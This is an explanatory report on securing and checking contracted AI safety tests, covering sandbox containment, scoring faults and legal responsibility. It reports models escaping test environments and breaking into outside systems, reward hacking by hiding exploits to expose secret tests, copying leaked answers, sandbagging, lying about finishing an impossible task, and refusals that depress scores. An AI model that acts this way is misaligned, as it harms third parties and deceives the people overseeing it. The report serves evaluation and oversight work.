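Australian government guidance published in November 2026, *Securing AI testing environments*, likewise recommends limited permissions and short-lived credentials that operators can revoke quickly. Anthropic also wants testers to keep the keys to its models outside the environment where the model works, because a model that escaped could otherwise take them.

### A containment checklist

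In the Irregular case, each side could reasonably assume that the other had checked the connection. The best remedy is to give each task one owner and require that owner to show the other side the result. The division of tasks below is a proposal for contracted testing, where the developer writes the prompt and the tester provides the environment.

| Task | Owner | Evidence for the other side |
|---|---|---|
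| Test every network path before the first run and after every change | Tester | A log of the attempted connections, including the date and configuration |
| Check fictional companies, domains and software packages against real ones | Tester | The list of names and the date of the check |
| Confirm that the intended solution works | Tester | A completed solution in the same environment |
| State the permitted targets, actions and networks in the prompt | Developer | The final prompt, for the tester to compare with the environment |
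| Monitor network traffic and the model's actions live | Tester | A test alert that reaches both companies |
| Set stop conditions and rehearse a shutdown | Tester | The time it took to halt every run |
| Keep records of every run | Tester | A sample record before testing starts |
| Issue and withdraw logins | Developer | A current list of people with access |
| Agree who notifies whom | Developer | Names, telephone numbers and deadlines |

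A named employee of the developer should approve the start of testing only after seeing all this evidence. If the developer also supplies the environment, it should be responsible for the tester's technical tasks too, and a separate team should check the results.

In a hacking test the model is supposed to move from one machine to another, so for the network test, the tester should try to reach the internet from every machine, both directly and through any server that supplies software or passes on traffic. If every attempt fails, that shows only that the known paths are closed. Anthropic therefore also asks testers to have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox and then try to escape, under close supervision and without internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox. The model must stop and report if it succeeds. This exercise would be a sensible precaution against flaws like the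 one in OpenAI's proxy, although a failed escape attempt doesn't prove that escape is impossible.

Testers need to check domain names again before each round of tests, because someone can register a domain after the scenario is written. The tester could register the domain itself, which costs little and keeps the scenario realistic. It could also use an ending such as ".test" or ".example", which internet standards reserve so that nobody can own a domain under it, but a capable model may recognize the ending and treat the test as fake. The Mythos 5 incident shows that the names of software packages need the same care.

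Checking that the task has a solution matters for safety as well as test quality. The internal research model looked elsewhere when it couldn't reach its target, and AISI's prompts sometimes made the permitted route seem impossible. The tester should run the intended solution shortly before the test, because a simulated server can fail after an earlier check.

The model, as well as the staff, needs a way to stop a test. The early version of Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after it could not abort its task. A tester should give the model a simple command that ends the run and alerts a person, and explain in the prompt when to use it. A run that ends this way should count as incomplete, because counting it as an ordinary failure would lower the model's score for behaving well.

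The run records should follow the terms set out earlier for notice and tracing, and they need to be easy to search as a complete set. Anthropic missed its earliest incident because the first search did not cover every relevant transcript, even though they all still existed.

It is harder to decide who should notify whom, because the developer, the tester and the affected organisation may learn different things at different times. A workable rule is that whichever company discovers a possible breach tells the other at once, and the developer contacts the affected organisation within a day or two. If the developer doesn't, the contract should allow the tester to. Neither company should have to finish its investigation first, since the affected organisation may need to change stolen passwords immediately.

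Delays in disclosing breaches are common. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at the security company Mitiga points out that OpenAI told Australia about a separate breach 84 days after it happened. He sells security services, so he has an interest in making companies worry, but his complaint that official guidance pays too little attention to victims is fair.

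### What the companies have changed

Anthropic has gone furthest in publishing specific rules. By 31 August it had asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards against hacking to commit to these rules, and said it was following them internally. AISI and Irregular have described some changes they have completed and others still in progress.

| Task | Anthropic | AISI | Irregular |
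|---|---|---|---|
| Network paths | No internet by default; a check before every evaluation | Building finer controls; staff must justify internet access | Has added safeguards and is strengthening containment |
| Names | Not in the published rules | Not mentioned in its lessons | Says testers need repeated, more systematic checks |
| Working solution | Required before a run | Adding checks | Not mentioned in its lessons |
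| Scope in the prompt | Required, worded as instructions | Plans to limit out-of-scope behaviour in advance | Plans a clearer process for agreeing each set-up |
| Live monitoring | Required; already uses a classifier that blocks escape attempts | Introducing it | Improving monitoring and expanding manual review |
| Stopping a run | The monitor must end it and alert a person | New monitoring will be able to block actions | Strengthening its response procedures |
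| Records and notification | Not in the published rules | Auditing past tests | Wants an agreed framework for sharing transcripts |

Anthropic's rules cover the technical causes of its incidents well but include little about what the companies should do afterwards, which is surprising given how long it took for all the Irregular cases to become public. The rules also allow internet access in some tests of unreleased models, if Anthropic and the tester judge that they can reliably detect and stop actions outside the declared scope. This seems reasonable in principle, but distinguishing a permitted download from the start of an attack is much harder than blocking all outside traffic.

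OpenAI promised in August to review how it approves internet access and reduced safeguards in outside tests, and to set clearer procedures for monitoring, stopping tests and reporting incidents. Irregular promised a white paper on running hacking tests securely, including standards for internet access, and OpenAI said it would take part. Irregular does not appear to have published the paper by mid-November.

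On 16 October three American agencies, including the National Institute of Standards and Technology, published ten voluntary practices for incidents during AI training and testing. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies advise organisations to expect that AI agents will often find and exploit mistakes in their controls. They recommend that organisations send outside traffic through a monitored gateway that allows only approved destinations, and start testing only when their leaders are satisfied with the risk assessment. The Australian guidance also warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards, which fits the evidence from Mythos 5.

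METR has agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents. It will receive transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees can share confidential information with it. The agreement lasts an initial eight weeks, which METR and Anthropic can extend. AISI also said it intended to have METR review its July runs. METR published a report on Anthropic on 5 November, but it covered the company's use of AI in research and was separate from the investigation, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

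Anthropic had already resumed outside hacking tests by 31 August, before it announced the agreement with METR. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that the American practices call for confirming containment before agents return to work. A developer may not need to fully investigate why its model misbehaved before resuming tests, but it does need someone other than the team that built the environment to confirm that the connection is closed, the monitor works and the shutdown stops every run.

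## Checking the contractor's results

A contractor can contain a model perfectly and still deliver a wrong score. The developer should insist on seeing the transcripts, because most of the faults that can distort a score can't be detected from the score alone.

| Fault | Usual effect on an ability score | How it shows | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Too high | The model succeeds in very few steps, or interferes with the scorer | Close the shortcut and run the task again |
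| Leaked answers | Too high | The answer appears before the work that should produce it | Remove the answer or replace the task |
| Refusals | Too low | The model stops early, or submits an excuse as its answer | Count them separately and rerun with a helpful-only model |
| Broken tasks | Usually too low | Every attempt fails at the same point, or good work scores zero | Repair the task and rerun every model |
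| Sandbagging | Too low | The model fails easy tasks but solves harder ones, or does worse when it has a reason to fail | Compare runs with and without that reason |
| Careless scoring | Either | Two graders mark the same transcript differently | Write clearer rules and grade again |

OpenAI advises evaluators to review a sample of runs for such problems in every assessment.

### Successes that don't count

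METR's time-horizon estimate for GPT-5.4 fell from about 13 hours to about 6 after human reviewers read the transcripts and found that some of the successes came from reward hacking.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the routine for making such corrections. METR runs each task six times, for about 1,000 runs in total. Language models, keyword searches and staff flag suspicious runs, then several people check them and settle the scores. The runs should in theory take about a day, but the whole process typically takes at least one or two weeks. A contractor given time only for the runs is therefore likely to produce the uncorrected number.

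An evaluator that finds cheating must still decide how to score it. METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol hiding exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal one task's secret tests, and extracting source code that described the expected answer in another. METR's three estimates for the model differ in both size and uncertainty.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
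| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not given; far beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

Counting a cheating run as a failure may understate the model's ability, because the model might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding these runs left METR with no data for several of the longest tasks, which is why that interval is so wide. It is better to close the shortcut and run the task again. If there isn't time, the contractor should report all three figures, as METR did. The developer should also choose the main scoring rule before anyone sees the results, so that it can't pick the answer it prefers.

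Contractors can find many of a test's shortcuts by trying to cheat on it themselves before they run it on a model. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) describes an automated tool that tried this on ten popular tests of AI agents. On nine of them, it could cheat on almost every task, mostly because of design flaws that affected the whole test. These flaws make the scores less trustworthy, but a single repair may fix hundreds of tasks.

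Leaked answers can be harder to spot, since a model may use one without identifying this as cheating. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) describes using language models to search transcripts for four kinds of fault, then having people check a sample. One task was to run three programs from a published study and report the labels on the final graph. GPT-5.4 found the labels in the code that draws the graph and never ran the programs. In a coding test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the official fix in the project's history and copied it, including the explanatory comment.

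Other cases are ambiguous. In a hacking test, Claude Opus 4.6 already knew a secret key that the software's makers had written into their public code. A real attacker could know it too, so this should probably count as a success in a test of practical danger, but it should not in a test of whether the model can discover new flaws.

Transcripts won't reveal every leaked answer. When Mohl and colleagues deliberately gave models the correct solution, the models often ignored it and wrote their own, which sometimes failed. A contractor should therefore check the test files for answers as well as read the transcripts.

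### Failures that don't count

A developer that wants to launch has a reason to look for cheating among the model's successes, because every success it disqualifies makes the model look less dangerous. The developer has less reason to look for refusals and broken tasks among the failures. If the reviewers read only the successes, their corrections can only lower the score, so the contract should require them to read the failures too.

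A keyword search is not enough to find refusals. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that scored unexpectedly low on a set of 40 hacking challenges. The researchers read some transcripts and found the model declining important steps as "too dangerous" or giving up halfway. A search for words such as "sorry" and "not able" found a few of these cases but missed others, because models refuse in many ways. Some refuse at first and comply later, so a reader needs to look at the whole run.

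A refusal can look like an ordinary wrong answer. UK AISI found both refusals and faulty tools in the 6,390 test runs covered by its paper *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*. According to Mohl and colleagues, one model refused about 30% of its tasks by submitting the refusal as its answer.

Broken tasks often reject a correct answer because of its form. Another task in the test with the graph labels asked for the colour of a line, and the scorer accepted "blue" but rejected "light blue" and the code for a matching colour. Other tasks didn't state how many digits a number should have. Missing software and failed connections also break tasks, but a developer has to know the test well to judge whether these problems are faults. Setting up the software was meant to be part of the graph-label test, and one of the automated readers wrongly reported the difficulties as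 faults.

It helps to inspect both the task and some attempts at it. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) gives the example of a scorer that is too strict about the order of results, which may go unnoticed until a model submits a correct answer in a different order. The contractor should run a known correct solution through the scorer before the test, and afterward look closely at any task that every model failed.

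Sandbagging is the hardest of these faults to rule out. In 2025, Apollo Research reported in *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* that GPT-5 would deliberately underperform to avoid losing capabilities. GPT-5.5 was the first OpenAI model Apollo had tested that didn't sandbag on any of its sandbagging tasks. On one of them, it scored 99.6% even though it had a reason to score below 50%.

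The result is harder to interpret because the model's reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test in 52% of the samples that gave it this reason to fail. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, the 52% applies only to this task. The figure across all of Apollo's tests was 22.1%.

A high score is still good evidence of ability, because a model can't get 99.6% by holding back. Awareness of being tested matters for a different claim, that the model would also answer honestly when it didn't suspect a test. Contractors who measure dangerous abilities mostly have to worry about a low score from a model that thinks it knows what the test is for. The model may be wrong about that. The trade publication Forkast reports that in one of Apollo's sandbagging tests of GPT-5.6, the model was completely mistaken about what was being measured in about 70% of samples. A contractor should report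 how often the model suspected a test, but shouldn't adjust the score based on a guess about how much the suspicion affected it.

### How many runs to read

If 5% of a contractor's runs have the wrong score, the chance that 59 randomly chosen runs are all scored correctly is 0.95^59, or just under 5%. A developer who checks 59 random runs therefore has a just over 95% chance of finding at least one error.

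This calculation assumes that the person checking notices every error. Mohl and colleagues make the same calculation for faults in tests, but assume that people catch 80% of the faults and automated readers catch only 50%. The table extends the calculation to lower error rates.

| Share of runs with the wrong score | Runs to check if the reader catches every error | If the reader catches 80% | If the reader catches 50% |
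|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 74 | 119 |
| 2% | 149 | 186 | 299 |
| 1% | 299 | 373 | 598 |

The developer should draw the sample itself from a complete list of runs. If the contractor chooses the runs, or sends every attempt at three convenient tasks, the calculation no longer applies.

A sample of 59 scores with no errors supports the claim that fewer than 5% of all the scores are wrong, but that may not be good enough. In a test with 800 runs, 5% is 40 runs, and 40 errors could change the conclusion if the model succeeded only ten times. When successes are rare, someone should read all of them. Someone should also read every run of a task that could decide whether the model crosses a threshold.

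Dubois and colleagues suggest other runs worth choosing deliberately:

- successes that took suspiciously few steps
- runs that reached a token limit, or came close to a limit on messages or steps
- tasks where repeated attempts gave very different results
- scores just above or below the pass mark
- failures on easy tasks by a model that solved harder ones.

Staff can cover more transcripts by reading only the beginning and end of some. When the developer estimates the error rate, it should keep the random sample separate from the runs it chose because they looked wrong.

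If the random sample contains one error in 59, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 8%. As well as correcting that score, the contractor should find the cause, check every run it could have affected, and let the developer draw a new sample. Ideally, the contract should require these steps and specify who pays for the extra work.

### Whether the graders agree

The developer also needs to know whether another competent grader would have given the same scores. Suppose two people independently grade 100 transcripts:

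| | Second grader: pass | Second grader: fail |
|---|---|---|
| **First grader: pass** | 20 | 10 |
| **First grader: fail** | 5 | 65 |

The two graders agree on 85 of the 100 transcripts, but they would often agree even if they ignored the contents, because both fail most transcripts. The first grader passes 30% and the second passes 25%. If they assigned those passes at random, both would pass 0.30 × 0.25 = 7.5% of the transcripts and both would fail 0.70 × 0.75 = 52.5%, so they would agree on 60% by chance.

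*Cohen's kappa* is the share of the remaining 40 points that the graders achieve. Their agreement is 25 points above chance, so kappa is 25/40, or 0.625. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

The correction can be large when passes are rare, as they often are in tests of dangerous abilities. If the graders had agreed on 85 failures and no passes, and split the other 15 in the same way, raw agreement would still be 85%, but kappa would be slightly below zero because they would never have agreed on a pass. A contractor that reports only raw agreement could unintentionally hide this.

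With 100 transcripts, the 95% interval around 0.625 is roughly 0.45 to 0.80, so a developer shouldn't reject a contractor for missing a target of 0.65. Looking at the 15 disagreements is usually more useful. If most of them come from one unclear rule, the graders can rewrite the rule and mark the affected runs again.

The direction of a grader's errors also matters. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), which tests models on legal questions, an automated grader agreed with people on 88.3% of answers. It wrongly rejected 10.8% and wrongly accepted only 0.9%, so it passed about 62% of the answers, while people passed 72%. In a test of a dangerous ability, a grader like that could put a model below a threshold it had actually reached.

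### How reliable graders are

Human graders don't always agree with each other either. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) found an average kappa of 0.801 between human graders on 1,994 items. Of the 54 automated graders it tested, 27 reached its top tier for resembling human graders. Human agreement can be much worse on harder material. In *BenGER* (2026), a test of German legal reasoning, the highest and lowest marks that experts independently gave the same answer differed by an average of 23.9 raw points, comparable to several grade points in German legal exams.

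Automated graders vary just as widely. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reports a median kappa of 0.78 between automated graders and human experts across ten studies. It also cites a study with 80% raw agreement but a kappa of only 0.59. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) tested how models respond to people showing signs of psychosis. Three automated graders had kappas between 0.56 and 0.75 against the human consensus. On individual criteria, kappas ranged from 0.34 to 1.00, so a grader with an acceptable average can still agree poorly with humans on a particular criterion.

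Clear instructions seem to help automated graders a lot. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) gave an automated grader written notes for each step of a task, ran it several times and took the majority verdict. The grader's agreement with a human grader, measured by kappa, was between 0.84 and 0.92. In *BenGER*, agreement was highest on the parts of an answer with structured criteria. These tests cover different subjects, so they can't prove that the instructions made the difference, but better instructions take little effort to write.

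An automated grader can still do worse on new material. In *BenGER*, the correlation between automated and human marks for reaching the correct result fell from 0.76 on answers written by people to 0.62 on answers written by models. A contractor should therefore check its grader on transcripts from the model under test, or at least from a similar one, and repeat the check if it changes the grader. Ideally, the people who provide the comparison marks wouldn't know the grader's results.

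Graders must also check what the model did instead of accepting its account. Apollo gave GPT-5.5 an impossible programming task, and the model lied about completing it in 29% of samples. Singapore AISI (2026), which tested agents jointly with a Korean institute, found mismatches between what agents claimed and what they did, and gaps in how automated graders interpreted the runs.

Automated readers find it harder to spot faults in a test than to mark answers. Mohl and colleagues' GPT-5.4 reader caught 74% of the failures caused by faulty tools, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the same instructions caught 17%. Counting a flag from either model raised the share to 78%, but only about one flag in seven was a real fault. The human graders also disagreed, reasonably, about what counted as a fault. Automated reading is a good way to decide which transcripts people should read first, but at this level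 of accuracy it is weak evidence that a test is sound.

### Tests with a known answer

A developer can test the contractor as well as the model by including some work whose correct result it already knows.

One method is to have the contractor test an older model alongside the new one. If the developer's staff have repeatedly measured the older model at about 60% and the contractor gets 35%, the contractor's setup or scoring probably has a fault, and its score for the new model is likely to be too low as well. Adding 25 points to the new score wouldn't reliably correct it, because the fault may affect the two models differently. A correct result for the older model is reassuring, but the contractor could still get the new model's score wrong, because the new model may refuse more often or need a tool that the older one couldn't use.

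The other method is to plant faults. The developer can include one in the paid trial used to choose a contractor, then plant more during the real work without saying which tasks are affected. It might leave an answer in a file, remove a program that a task needs, or change a correct answer in the scoring key. It must exclude these tasks from the final score. Because models often ignore an answer left for them, the developer should also plant some finished transcripts in which the fault is plainly visible.

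A few planted faults can expose a careless contractor but are too few to prove that one is careful. A contractor that finds all of ten planted faults may still miss up to about a quarter of such faults, since a reader who catches 74% of them would find all ten about 5% of the time. Mohl and colleagues suggest using about 100 confirmed faults to get a useful estimate of how many an automated reader catches. If there is one real fault in every ten transcripts, people would have to read about 1,000 transcripts to find 100, so planting faults is much quicker.

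Planted faults are especially useful when the contractor reports finding nothing, for example after a search for jailbreaks. The developer can give the contractor a second version of the safeguards with, say, eight weaknesses that the developer already knows about. If the contractor finds only two of them, its failure to find any in the real version is weak evidence that there are none. Finding seven would make that result more convincing, though any weaknesses in the real version may be harder to find than the known ones.

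### Judging results without the transcripts

Someone outside the company usually has only the system card or the contractor's report. OpenAI's guidance says reports should explain how testers looked for each kind of fault and how confirmed cases changed the score. A reader can check for these explanations, the number of refusals, who graded the runs, and how well the graders agreed.

A report showing that METR-style reviewers disqualified 14 of 90 successes deserves more confidence than one that mentions no problems, even though it looks worse. If a report on a long test of a current model mentions no cheating, refusals or broken tasks, probably nobody looked carefully, though a test without these problems is possible. Confidentiality is rarely a good reason to omit the number of disqualified runs, because that number wouldn't help an attacker.

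### When the two results differ

For important tests, the developer should repeat part of the work itself. Suppose the model succeeds in 18 of 60 runs (30%) in-house and 30 of 60 (50%) at the contractor, a gap of 20 percentage points. The standard error of the gap is √(0.3 × 0.7/60 + 0.5 × 0.5/60), or about 8.8 points. The 95% interval is therefore 20 ± 1.96 × 8.8, or roughly 3 to 37 points.

The interval excludes zero, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference, but it is wide enough that the real difference could be very small or very large. If the contractor had succeeded 24 times, the interval would have run from about −7 to 27 points, and the developer couldn't have told whether there was any difference. Each side would need about 350 runs to have an 80% chance of detecting a real gap between 30% and 40%, so a small repeat can catch a serious fault but can't confirm that two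 results are the same.

The formula treats the runs as independent, which they may not be. If the 60 runs are six attempts at each of ten tasks, all 12 extra successes could come from two tasks that the model always fails in-house and always completes at the contractor. The developer should compare the results task by task before doing any more statistics.

Some disagreements come mainly from how each side counts. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 passed 14 of 15 simulated network attacks, or 93%. Irregular reported an average success rate of 26% on its own long hacking challenges, and the UK AI Security Institute reported success in one of ten attempts at a 32-step attack on a corporate network. But OpenAI counted a scenario as passed if any of 16 attempts succeeded. A model that succeeds in 10% of attempts would pass such a scenario about 81% of the time (1 − 0.9^16). GPT-5.5 also solved seven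 of Irregular's 11 challenges at least once, despite its 26% average. The three organizations used different tasks, so their results may still conflict, but by much less than it appears from the headline figures.

Other disagreements between results are real. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a test in which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of software flaws of a common type. Another team gave the same model a better harness, and it exploited 71% in one attempt and 100% with several. The case is old, but the 5% result would have been badly misleading even if scored carefully.

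A developer can usually find the cause of a disagreement by starting with the cheapest checks:

1. Confirm that both sides used the same version of the model, the same safeguards and the same counting rule.
2. Exchange transcripts and grade each other's runs.
3. Take the tasks with the largest gaps and run them on the other side's setup.
4. Read the successful and failed attempts at those tasks side by side.

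In the example, if the developer's graders pass only 19 of the contractor's 60 runs, the difference is almost entirely in the scoring. If they pass all 30 that the contractor passed, the developer should look at the model version, the harness and the budget.

Until they find the cause, the developer shouldn't average the two results, because the average of 40% may describe neither setup. For a dangerous ability, it should use the higher score once reviewers have confirmed that the successes are honest. Barnett and Thiergart explain that a success proves the model can do the task, while a failure may only mean that the tester didn't find the right method. They also argue that tests of this kind can't establish an upper limit on a model's ability. Some low scores may still be useful for a release decision. Barnett and Thiergart accept that testers could in principle assess the risk of misuse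 if they were better than any attacker at finding dangerous abilities, but doubt that current tests meet this condition.

In a comparison between two models, however, there is no reason to favor the higher score, and both models need to be retested in the same setup. If the launch date arrives before anyone has explained a gap between results on a dangerous ability, the developer can delay the release or apply the protections that the higher score would require. Either way, the system card should give both results.

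## Who answers for the tests: law, standards and practice in other industries

A developer can hire an outside firm to run its tests, and the contract can make that firm repay the developer if the work goes wrong, but the developer keeps any duty that the law places on it. If a regulator asks why a company released a badly tested model, a contractor's mistake may explain the failure but is not normally a defence.

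The EU's AI Act places its duties for general-purpose models on the *provider*, the company that puts the model on the European market. If a model poses systemic risk, its provider must evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The provider may hire help with all of this, but it pays any fines, which can reach 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

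Under ordinary law, a customer can sue the contractor for breach of contract, and a victim can sue it for negligence. But none of the AI laws described below gives a contractor regulatory duties of its own for the tests it runs, except California's new rules for auditors, which might cover some testers.

A contractor's mistake can also become the developer's false statement. Illinois and California forbid developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempt statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. If a contractor reports a hacking score that is far too low and the developer publishes it in a system card, the developer could much more easily argue that it acted reasonably if it had read a sample of transcripts and repeated some of the tasks than if it had simply copied the number.

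### The European code

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) sets out how companies can meet the AI Act's duties for general-purpose AI (GPAI). Signing is voluntary, and ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* explains that companies can show compliance in other ways. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, while Meta refused. The Commission has been able to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026, although providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply.

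Signatories must test their models internally and have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate them. An evaluator is independent if it doesn't depend on the developer for finance, operations or management, and the developer doesn't control its conclusions. It is qualified if it has expertise in the risk being evaluated, experience evaluating models and suitable information security, and agrees to protect any confidential information it needs.

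Contracted testing would not normally satisfy this duty, because a firm that runs the developer's tests and returns the scores doesn't reach its own conclusion about the risk. The Code also forbids the developer to store or analyse an outside evaluator's test inputs and outputs without permission, but a developer needs a contractor's transcripts to check the work. The same firm might qualify under a separate contract that let it choose its methods and write its own findings. A fee alone probably wouldn't disqualify it, but a small firm that earned most of its income from one developer would have trouble claiming financial independence, although the Code sets no specific limit on income from one customer.

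A contractor can still help with the internal tests. The Code lists suitable qualifications for testers, such as a relevant PhD or three years' work in the field, but does not require them to be employees.

A developer does not need outside evaluators in two situations. One is when the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a model that has already been through the full process, or that was on the market before the Code appeared. The new model must score no higher than the earlier one on relevant quick benchmarks, apart from negligible or harmless differences. The developer must also foresee no materially different way for it to cause harm and know of no other difference that would materially increase the risk. A smaller relative of an assessed model, such as GPT-6 Luna, is the obvious candidate, but low scores alone would not be enough.

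The second exemption applies when a developer has looked for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one. The developer must have started the search early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The think tank interface had proposed making a failed four-week search the only ground for exemption. That would have been stricter, since the first exemption lets a developer decide for itself that a new model resembles an old one. A developer could exploit the search exemption by offering terms that no careful evaluator would accept. However, the Code also requires developers to give outside evaluators adequate access, information and time, so a call that offered them five days with the model should not count as a serious search.

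The Code also gives at least 20 business days as an example of an appropriate period for evaluations, for most risks and methods. This period includes designing, debugging, running and analysing the tests, and applies to internal teams as well as outsiders. Because it is not a fixed minimum, the four days SecureBio had with GPT-6 Astra would not automatically breach the Code, but a signatory would need a good explanation for such a short period.

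### The annual audit in Illinois

Illinois will be the first American state to require outside evaluations of AI safety practices, according to the governor's office, as cited by StateScoop. The state's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) became law in July 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audits begin a year later.

The Illinois General Assembly's engrossed bill, a version from before final passage, covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish and follow a *frontier AI framework*, which describes how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. In a yearly audit, an independent third party checks whether the developer has complied with these and related duties.

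The auditor may see unredacted documents and anything else it reasonably needs, although the developer can require it to work on the premises and restrict its notes. Its report must assess the developer's internal controls, explain the audit's methods, and disclose any conflicts of interest held by the people who worked on it. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy.

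No amount of contracted testing counts as an audit or satisfies this duty, though the auditor may well examine the contracted tests. If a developer promises in its framework that an outside firm will test every new model, and the firm tests only half of them, the auditor should report it.

Under Illinois's AI safety law, the developer is liable for violations. The Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) puts the penalty for a first violation at up to $1 million. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, according to a summary by the government technology supplier Carahsoft, and private citizens can't sue under it.

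Under the engrossed bill, sending a model to an outside firm for evaluation does not count as deploying it, so the developer doesn't have to publish a release report first. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours of learning enough to believe one has occurred. This duty applies only to developers, so a contractor that discovers an incident has to report it only if its contract says so. The definition is narrow, mostly covering deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm, so it probably would not have included the break-ins during Irregular's tests.

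### California, New York and the White House

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both require large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and protections against them, but neither requires an audit, according to *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, by the law firm Latham & Watkins.

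A developer could therefore describe contracted testing in its framework and comply, as long as the description is accurate. It must be more careful about promising independent evaluation, because SB 53 requires developers to follow the frameworks they publish, and California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. SB 53 also requires large developers to summarise how far "third-party evaluators" were involved in assessing a new model, but that term, like other labels for outside testers, doesn't prove they were independent.

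In September 2026 California passed two laws about outside organisations that check AI systems. According to Kalkar and colleagues, SB 813 lets an organisation apply to the state to become an *independent verification organisation*, which checks whether an AI system meets set requirements. Applicants must show expertise, independence and documented methods. Developers don't have to hire one of these organisations. AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors, who must register by 2029. A firm that only runs the tests its clients request should check whether the law's definition of an auditor covers it.

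Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, voluntarily promising to have internal controls, a board committee and an outside auditor or evaluator. No regulator can enforce the accord. According to ITPro, OpenAI says its agreements with four embedded assessors support its commitments under the accord. Contracted testing would be a poor way to keep a promise of independent assessment, but the main penalty for relying on it would be embarrassment. A company that falsely said it had kept the promise might face a separate claim for deceiving customers or investors.

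| Rule | Would contracted testing satisfy it? | Who is answerable | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Not the duty to use independent evaluators; it can support internal tests | The developer, under the AI Act | Voluntary; the Act's underlying duties are enforceable |
| Illinois SB 315 | No, it requires an audit of compliance | The developer | Law; takes effect in January 2027, with audits from 2028 |
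| California SB 53 | Yes, if the developer's framework describes it accurately | The developer | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Probably, on the same condition | The developer | Law; takes effect in January 2027 |
| California SB 813 | Developers have no duty to satisfy | The verification organisation, for keeping its designation | Law; designation required by 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | Developers have no duty to satisfy | The auditor, for registering | Law; registration required by 2029 |
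| White House Accord | Poorly, since it promises independent assessment | Nobody, in law | Signed; unenforceable |
| FRONTIER AI Act | No, it would require a licensed verification organisation | Nobody yet | A bill in Congress |

### A federal bill and a lawsuit

The FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026 with support from both parties, would go further than Illinois law. Verification organisations licensed through the Department of Commerce would assess the largest developers every six months. In October, Kalkar and colleagues still listed the bill as only introduced. They also describe a discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which would likewise require two audits a year but would override some state AI laws. A developer preparing for the Illinois audits should watch that draft, but it would be unwise to stop preparing because of it.

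In mid-November 2026 California sued OpenAI. According to ITPro, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the attack on Hugging Face one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", and blamed a culture that puts growth and speed ahead of safety. ITPro does not name the laws the suit relies on, and the state's claims are so far only allegations. OpenAI's own staff ran the test that led to the attack, so the case is unlikely to settle who pays when a contractor's environment fails. But it shows that a state may sue over what a model does during testing, before any customer has used it.

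### Drug trials

Older industries have decades of experience with paying outsiders to do safety work. Drug companies routinely hire contract research organisations to recruit hospitals, monitor trials and analyse data.

The 2025 international guideline on good clinical practice, ICH E6(R3), lets the company sponsoring a trial transfer any or all of its trial activities to a contractor. The sponsor keeps ultimate responsibility and must oversee the contractor's work, including important work the contractor subcontracts. The guideline is meant to protect participants and keep the data reliable. It makes sense to hold the sponsor responsible because participants did not choose the contractor, and the sponsor controls the money and gains most from a favourable result.

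The US rule 21 CFR 312.52 adds a duty for the contractor. A sponsor may transfer its legal obligations to a contract research organisation, but only in writing. Unless the sponsor transfers all of them, the document must list each one transferred, and any not listed stay with the sponsor. A contractor that fails to meet an obligation it accepted is subject to the same regulatory action as a sponsor would be. The regulator can therefore act against the firm that did the work, which may be the only one that could have prevented the failure.

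An AI law could copy the American rule. A tester might agree in writing to check every network connection before a hacking test, and then answer to a regulator if it didn't. In Irregular's tests, a written list of the tester's duties, with all others left to the developer, would at least have shown who was responsible for checking the connections. Developers and testers can already put such a list in their contracts, but without a new law it would bind only the two of them.

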